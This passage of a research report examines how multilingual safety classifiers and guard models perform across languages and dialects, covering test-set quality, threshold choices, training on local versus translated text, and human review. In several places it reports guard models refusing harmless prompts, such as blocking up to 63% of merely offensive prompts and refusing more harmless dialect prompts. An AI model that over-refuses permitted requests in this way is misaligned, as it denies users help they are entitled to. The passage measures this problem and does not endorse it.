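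The word list and the toxicity classifier showed the opposite pattern, tending to miss less hate in languages where they flagged more harmless statements (rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73). The word list's errors depended on how many of a language's words it contained, and the classifier's on how its scores were calibrated. Judging by wording may cause both kinds of error, but it doesn't usually make both common in the same community.

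The trial has several other limits. Its cases are short, mostly templated statements of hate speech, so the results may not apply to threats, scams or distress. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots. The hateful and harmless cases are not matched pairs, so they differ in more than their purpose. All eleven languages have far more online text than Hausa or Khmer, and gaps could be wider in languages with so little text. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have seen its cases in training.

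### Natural language or comparable tests?

For Multilingual HateCheck, one native-speaking expert per language adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. The resulting test has 36,582 cases, 88.6% of them from templates. It exposed weaknesses that ordinary testing had missed. Röttger and colleagues' own model had an average F1 of 84.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) on Spanish tweets held out from its training data, but only 69.5 on the Spanish cases. It also wrongly flagged about 90% of Arabic statements that condemned hate by referring to it directly.

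Because the cases are adaptations, the Polish set could be harder than the Dutch one for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The labels also vary in reliability. Three native speakers checked every case, and the share on which at least two rejected the expert's label ranged from 0.7% in Italian to 21.2% in French. The experts attributed most of these disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines, and kept all the cases. If they were right, careless labelling lowered the French standard in the five-system trial.

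The choice of what to test also reflects where a test was developed. The original English test drew on interviews with 21 people working for organisations in the UK, the US and Germany. The multilingual version drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of its languages, and uses one widely spoken variety of each language, such as Egyptian Arabic. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) adds six kinds of test for Hindi because the English ones don't fully apply.

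Literal translation makes test sets easier to compare, but it can change how harmful the text is. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that a mistranslated slur or sarcastic remark may become harmless and inflate a system's score. This applies to a chatbot, which will look safe if it answers the harmless version. But a classifier will look worse if it correctly passes text that is still labelled harmful, as could happen with RabakBench's Tamil translations. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, recommends against using machine translations or text written by language models that nobody has checked.

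Native authorship and careful labelling can matter more to a classifier's score than the size of the language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites a hate speech competition in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of north-east India with little online text, than in English (F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). Annotators had also agreed more on the Bodo posts. Differences in scores between languages may therefore partly reflect differences between the test sets.

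### Real posts in 15 African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) used real tweets instead of artificial templates. Native speakers labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and another native speaker checked the quality in each language. The researchers found the tweets largely through keywords, some suggested by followers of local influencers.

Searching by keyword alone returned many harmless tweets. In a Hausa pilot, most tweets were neutral because some words change meaning between regions. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Such tweets make good natural contrast cases because people wrote them for their own purposes. But a test built from known terms, like this one, can't show how often a classifier misses harm in words nobody thought to list.

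Before the main labelling, native speakers of Hausa and several other languages picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive. Muhammad and colleagues think this partly explains why annotators agreed more in some languages than in others (κ from 0.46 to 0.81). Differences in agreement therefore don't show which community's speech is harder to judge.

An average score can also hide failure on a rare label. The Yorùbá and Zulu training sets each contained fewer than 200 hateful tweets. A model trained only on Yorùbá almost completely failed to identify hate, with an F1 of 6.9, but its average was 57.4 because it scored 84.2 for abuse and 81.0 for neutral tweets.

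### Harmless questions with a "harmful" label

*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five safety classifiers on four public datasets covering 18 languages. The performance of all five varied widely between languages, but some labels were also wrong or debatable. In MultiJail, for example, every prompt counts as harmful, including "Who are the people getting married?" and a question about the duties of a good wife.

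Harmless cases mislabeled as harmful can create an apparent gap between two languages that a classifier serves equally well. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of truly harmful cases in both languages and never flags a harmless one. If all the labels in one test set are correct, its measured recall there is 90%. If 20 of every 100 cases labeled harmful in the other set are really harmless, it will flag only 72 of them, and its measured recall will be 18 points lower.

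Three of the four datasets contained only prompts labelled harmful, so they couldn't reveal over-flagging. On the fourth, Vajjala found that the two best classifiers often flagged harmless prompts. The gap between their accuracy on harmless prompts and on harmful ones was also wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi than in languages with more online text.

Someone who knows the language has to read the test cases, because automatic format checks won't find faults like these. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a test for Indian languages whose format was almost entirely clean, but people checking it by hand still found problems.

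### How many tests meet these standards?

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 collections of test cases, 27 of which concern safety. They scored each from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, including native authorship, local categories of harm and separate results for each language. The weakest area was dialect and mixed language, where 18 of the 27 safety collections scored 0. Only five systematically measured how often systems reject harmless text, and seven did not address this.

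They recommend much the same things as the protocol: text written by native speakers, separate results for each language, false-positive rates, and test cases in dialect and mixed language. They add that local communities should help define what counts as harm, and that tests should resemble real platforms, where harmful posts are rare.

The scores are only moderately reliable. A second reviewer rescored 12 of the 37 collections and gave the same score 51% of the time and a score within one point 92% of the time. Agreement was among the lowest for dialect and native authorship (κ of 0.21 for both), so the finding about dialect depends heavily on one person's judgement. The reviewers later sharpened their definitions and updated the scores. A high score also doesn't guarantee a sound test. RabakBench tied for the highest total, but a system that flagged everything would have ranked first on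 it.

A dataset can be good in one language and poor in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets separately. Some text described as native-authored was machine-translated from English. One project translated material into Hausa and Swahili by the same process, but only the Swahili passed the project's own quality threshold.

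They found no native-language test material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, so the datasets offer no sound way to measure how well a classifier serves speakers of either language for those harms.

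## Which remedies catch more harm, and at what cost?

Training on text by local people has the best record of any remedy for vocabulary blind spots. Translated training data helps guard models recognise familiar harms in more languages, but they learn little slang from it. Most remedies that catch more harm also flag more harmless speech, although TWGuard, the Taiwanese guard model, reduced both missed harm and false alarms.

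### Lowering one dialect's threshold

An operator can catch more harm in a dialect without new data by lowering the classifier's flagging threshold for that dialect alone. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 messages in a dialect, 200 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught (of 200) | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
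| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 490 | 23% |

The lower threshold catches 50 more harmful messages but also flags 392 more harmless ones, nearly eight for each extra catch. If the harmful messages are threats against other speakers of the dialect, those people gain some protection. But speakers of the same dialect also wrote the 392 harmless messages that are now flagged, while nothing changes for speakers of the standard language.

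The change is worthwhile if one missed threat does more damage than about eight false flags. That is easy to accept when a flag only brings up a helpline banner, but much harder when it suspends an account.

The lower threshold still misses 50 harmful messages, some of which may contain words the classifier has never seen.

### Adding words to the list

People add lay terms to health vocabularies slowly. Between 2018 and 2020, the MedlinePlus vocabulary gained lay terms for only 28 more medical concepts. *An automated method to enrich consumer health vocabularies using GloVe word embeddings* describes a way to find new terms automatically, based on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. It works in four steps:

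1. The researchers collected about 800,000 posts from the health forum MedHelp. They removed very common words and cut the rest down to their stems, so that "fatigue" and "fatigued" count as one word.
2. The GloVe algorithm counted how often each pair of words appeared close together, within a window of 30 words.
3. It condensed these counts into a vector, a list of 400 numbers, for each word.
4. The researchers took a "seed", a lay term already linked to a medical concept, and ranked other words by how closely their vectors matched the seed's. The top-ranked words became candidates for the same concept.

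The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The best version of the method also inserted synonyms from WordNet, a general English dictionary for software, around each seed before counting. "I had a headache" became "I had a worry cephalalgia headache concern vexation". "Cephalalgia" is a medical word for a headache, but the other three words are synonyms for its figurative sense, as in "this tax form is a headache".

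To test the method, the researchers took 944 concepts from the open consumer health vocabulary, used one lay term for each as the seed and checked whether the method found any of the other known terms. With ten candidates per concept, it found at least one for 58% of concepts, compared with 48% without WordNet. The paper's headline F1 of 61% is an average of this result and one from a smaller vocabulary, and a concept counts as a success if any of its ten candidates is right.

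A person would have to check the candidates, because adding them automatically would bring in many errors. The researchers recommend adding the top two per concept, but at that setting only 15.4% of the additions (about 290 of 1,888) matched the existing vocabulary. A term that doesn't match isn't always wrong. In the paper's sample lists, which are longer than two candidates, "swell" is a reasonable term for oedema, while "chilli" is clearly wrong for "feverish".

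The method also handles only single words that appear more than 100 times, so it misses "my nerves are bad" and most local words. Because GloVe gives each word one vector, the "sugar" in tea and the "sugar" that means diabetes share the same one.

Adding a correct term to a word list can still cause false alarms, because the list flags the word in every sense. For example, a list that includes "greeting", which means "crying" in Scots, would also flag the word when it means "saying hello". Training a classifier on examples of both senses would be safer.

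### Training on local text

Singapore's government uses a small classifier called LionGuard 2 to check text in its own AI services. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025, *LIONGUARD 2*) trained it on 26,207 texts. About 78% were comments from Singaporean forums and 8% were comments that a language model had reworded as chatbot requests. The rest came from public English datasets.

Language models also labelled the texts. The researchers picked three models by the same method as for RabakBench, the Singlish test set, and kept only texts that all three labelled the same way. This worked better than a majority vote, but it removes borderline cases, and an insult that all three models fail to recognise stays in the data labelled as harmless.

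LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network then converts those numbers into a safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for six kinds of harm. Only the small network needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. An operator could therefore retrain LionGuard 2 whenever new slang appears, and almost all the work would be collecting and labelling examples. In a pilot, further training of Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a specialised chip and gave a somewhat higher F1 on Singlish (89.8 compared with 85.8).

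Most of the improvement came from the local comments. The classifier reached an average F1 of 45.3 when trained on only the public English data, 80.3 on only the local comments, and 81.5 on both.

LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, and the next-best system in the comparison scored 69.6. Flagging every example would have scored 86.7, so this result is little help in judging false alarms. The comparison does show that LionGuard 2 missed at most 21% of the unsafe examples, while Llama Guard 3 missed at least half. LionGuard 2 rated about 10% of the Singlish examples unsafe overall even though none of its six harm scores reached the threshold. Tan and colleagues accept these mismatches as erring on the side of caution, but some are probably false alarms.

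The comparison also favours LionGuard 2 because the same team built RabakBench, using the same definitions of harm and the same way of choosing models to label the examples. If those models fail to recognise a word, they may mislabel examples containing it in both the training data and the test.

On a separate set of 391 cases written by native speakers, LionGuard 2 judged 85.5% of the Chinese cases correctly and 79.5% of the Malay ones, but only 40.7% of the Tamil ones. Flagging every Tamil case would have been right 66.7% of the time. The locally trained model also did worse than Llama Guard 3 as a general classifier, with an F1 of 70.5 against 82.2 on an English test set from OpenAI. LionGuard 2 depends on OpenAI's embedding model, so a change to that model could force the team to retrain and retest.

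Local training can look better than it is when most texts of one kind have the same label. Kabir and colleagues tested their Bangla classifier on 108 prompts from a collection based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. In Bangla script, it gave 84.3% of them the right severity level, while six general language models averaged 9.0%. But 88 of the 108 prompts belong to the top level, and the classifier had trained on others from the same collection. Assigning the top level to all 108 would have scored 81.5%.

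### Training on translated text

Many languages have little labelled local text, so developers often translate labelled English examples instead. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for eight languages, producing 386,661 examples including the English ones.

A language model identified the quarter of the English examples that were tied to a particular culture. Another model adapted these for each target culture, so that a question about a fake US Social Security card became one about a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document. Google Translate then translated all the examples. To catch translations that had added or removed harmful content, the researchers translated each text back into English and kept it only if an English guard model gave it the same label as the original.

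They trained several versions of their guard model and averaged F1 over eight tests in nine languages:

| Guard model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier guard model, trained on English | 64.2 |
| Trained on translations | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| With more synthetic examples and stricter filtering | 84.2 |
| PolyGuard | 83.1 |

Translation brought most of the gain, and cultural adaptation added about one point. Languages outside the training data also benefited. On one set of prompts in 17 languages, a version trained on four languages scored 84.3 and one trained on twelve scored 85.3.

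These results show that translated text can teach a guard model to recognise familiar kinds of harm in standard language, but not that it can teach slang or dialect. The cultural adaptation took place in English, before translation, so it changed names and institutions but not the way people phrase a threat. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly cover this linguistic side of culture. Several of the tests also contain translated prompts, which are more like the training data than like a teenager's messages.

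PolyGuard's training data has similar limits because its developers also relied on machine translation, with some human checks, and used labels from GPT-4o. Qwen3Guard covers far more languages, but its larger version still missed most implicit hate in romanised Hindi.

Training a classifier on translated slang can make it worse. The LionGuard 2 team tried adding GPT-4o mini's Malay and Tamil translations of its Singlish comments to the training data. F1 on RabakBench's Tamil examples fell from 50.9 with Singlish alone to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini had lost the abuse or misunderstood the context. When a translation loses the insult but keeps the label "unsafe", the classifier learns to treat harmless words as harmful. NVIDIA may have avoided this problem because it started with more standard English and filtered the translations.

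Broad guard models can stop chat models from helping with some harmful requests, but they can also block many prompts that should be answered. Kabir and colleagues calculated what would happen if PolyGuard or IndicGuard, a guard model for Indian languages, screened prompts before they reached six chat models. For prompts in Bangla script, the share of harmful requests that the chat models helped with would fall from 36% to 20% with PolyGuard and to 17% with IndicGuard. But across the tests, the guard models blocked up to 63% of prompts that were merely offensive and should have received a useful reply.

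### Reading several versions of one message

Text normalisation converts unusual spellings into a more standard form before classification. Replacing the original text with the standard form may erase the harmful part, as happened when software reduced a Tamil word used in sexual harassment to the word for "sprout".

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) avoids this by keeping the original message and adding four versions of it. The first cleans up punctuation, digits and invisible characters. The second adds Bangla-script equivalents of common romanised words, and the third marks the script of each part of the message. The fourth corrects frequent misspellings and colloquial spellings. A simple statistical model then looks for short sequences of letters and words in all five versions. Different spellings often share some of these sequences. For example, "lunga" and "loonga" both contain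 "nga".

The model learned from 1,664 prompts, a tiny number compared with PolyGuard's training data. These are the results on test prompts in six written forms of Bangla, including romanised and dialect text:

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 55.2% | 13.3% |

BanglaVeilGuard had some advantages in its test. Its training and test prompts came from the same sources, and the same rules produced most of the spelling variants in both. It also received a label for each prompt's written form, which a live system would have to work out. The test was probably smaller than the paper states, because no whole number out of the stated 204 harmful prompts gives 88.5%, but 85 out of 96 does.

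When the guard screened prompts for TigerLLM, a small Bangla chat model, the system refused 17 of 28 harmless prompts in dialect and 10 of 30 in standard Bangla. About 7% of harmful prompts got through in both dialect and standard Bangla. Dialect speakers therefore had more harmless prompts refused without being better protected, although the numbers are small and the two sets of prompts had different content.

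### Using what a chat model has already learned

A chat model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation are often similar. A classifier that uses these representations could learn to detect harm mainly from English examples and then detect it in other languages.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, first looked for the layer of the language model Llama 3.3 where this similarity was strongest. For each layer, they calculated

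score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

Subtracting the second average keeps a layer that represents every sentence in much the same way from looking ideal. Layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. The researchers then trained a small classifier on that layer's representations of 2,800 English examples and their translations, about 103,000 texts in all.

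OmniGuard averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual test sets, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, which was trained on about 1.9 million examples. OmniGuard adds almost no delay because it reuses representations that the chat model already computes.

OmniGuard is less accurate on everyday language than its average suggests. It scored about 94% on each of four sets made up largely of prompts for testing chatbots, but only 69% on Thai tweets and 73% on a Ukrainian toxicity dataset. PolyGuard was 2 to 3 points more accurate on the Thai and Ukrainian data (the Thai comparison uses a figure calculated from the published averages).

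OmniGuard also tends to do worse in languages that the chat model handles poorly. If the model has never learned "skelp", OmniGuard can't detect the threat from the model's internal representation. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

### Explaining the words in a policy

If a model reads a written policy, an operator can handle a new word by explaining it in the policy. The policy might say that "skelp" means "smack" in Scots and that an affectionate joke between friends is allowed. This takes minutes and requires no training examples, but somebody still has to know the word.

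OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model OpenAI developed it from. The strict scoring partly explains the low figures.

OpenAI published no results by language for this task. Its multilingual test used general-knowledge questions, on which the larger model scored up to 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. If the model understands Yoruba less well, it will probably apply a policy less reliably to Yoruba messages.

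OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that works from a written policy, which suggests using both. An operator can add a new expression to the policy on the day someone reports it, then train a faster classifier once it has enough examples. Many governments and companies could match LionGuard 2's training set of about 26,000 texts.

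### Sending uncertain messages to native speakers

A person who speaks the dialect can often tell whether a message is harmful when software can't, but no operator can have people read every message. One solution is to send them only the messages that the classifier labels with low confidence.

BanglaVeilGuard has a rule for this. It estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, safe, or sensitive but harmless, and blocks the prompt if the first probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it calculates

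uncertainty = 1 − the largest of the three probabilities

and marks the prompt for review if the result is at least 0.45. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.60, so the prompt goes to review. In Hassan and Hossain's tests, however, nobody reviewed these prompts. The system sent a standard refusal or asked for clarification, which may explain many of the refusals in dialect.

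Human reviewers could avoid most of the false alarms caused by a lower threshold. In the constructed example at the start of this section, 50 harmful and 392 harmless messages score between 0.3 and 0.5. If reviewers judge 90% of each group correctly, they will catch 45 of the harmful messages and wrongly block 39 of the harmless ones, instead of all 392. At a minute per message, the review would take a little over seven hours for every 10,000 messages the platform receives. Reviewers who don't know the dialect would take just as long and make more mistakes.

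Review also causes delay, which can be dangerous in a crisis. A chatbot can show a helpline number at once and leave the review for later, since showing the number unnecessarily does little harm. OpenAI sometimes takes a similar approach with Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, so that the user gets a reply without waiting for the check and the system can still step in afterwards.

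Privacy is a bigger problem in a small community. A reviewer who speaks the same dialect as the writer may live in the same town, and removing names won't always hide who wrote about a particular illness or family quarrel. Hiring reviewers who speak the dialect but live elsewhere would reduce this risk, though they may not know the newest local words.

The reviewers also have to read threats, abuse and descriptions of self-harm. An operator can spread this work over hundreds of people in a widely spoken language, but in a small dialect it may fall on three or four, and much of the abuse they read may be aimed at people like them. Operators can limit reviewers' exposure by sending them only uncertain messages, keeping shifts short and giving them the right to stop.

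But a classifier can be confident and wrong, and then no reviewer sees the message. So native speakers also need to read a random sample of the messages the classifier passes, the same kind of sample a platform needs to estimate recall. The threats they find are especially useful training examples because they contain the words the classifier hasn't learned.
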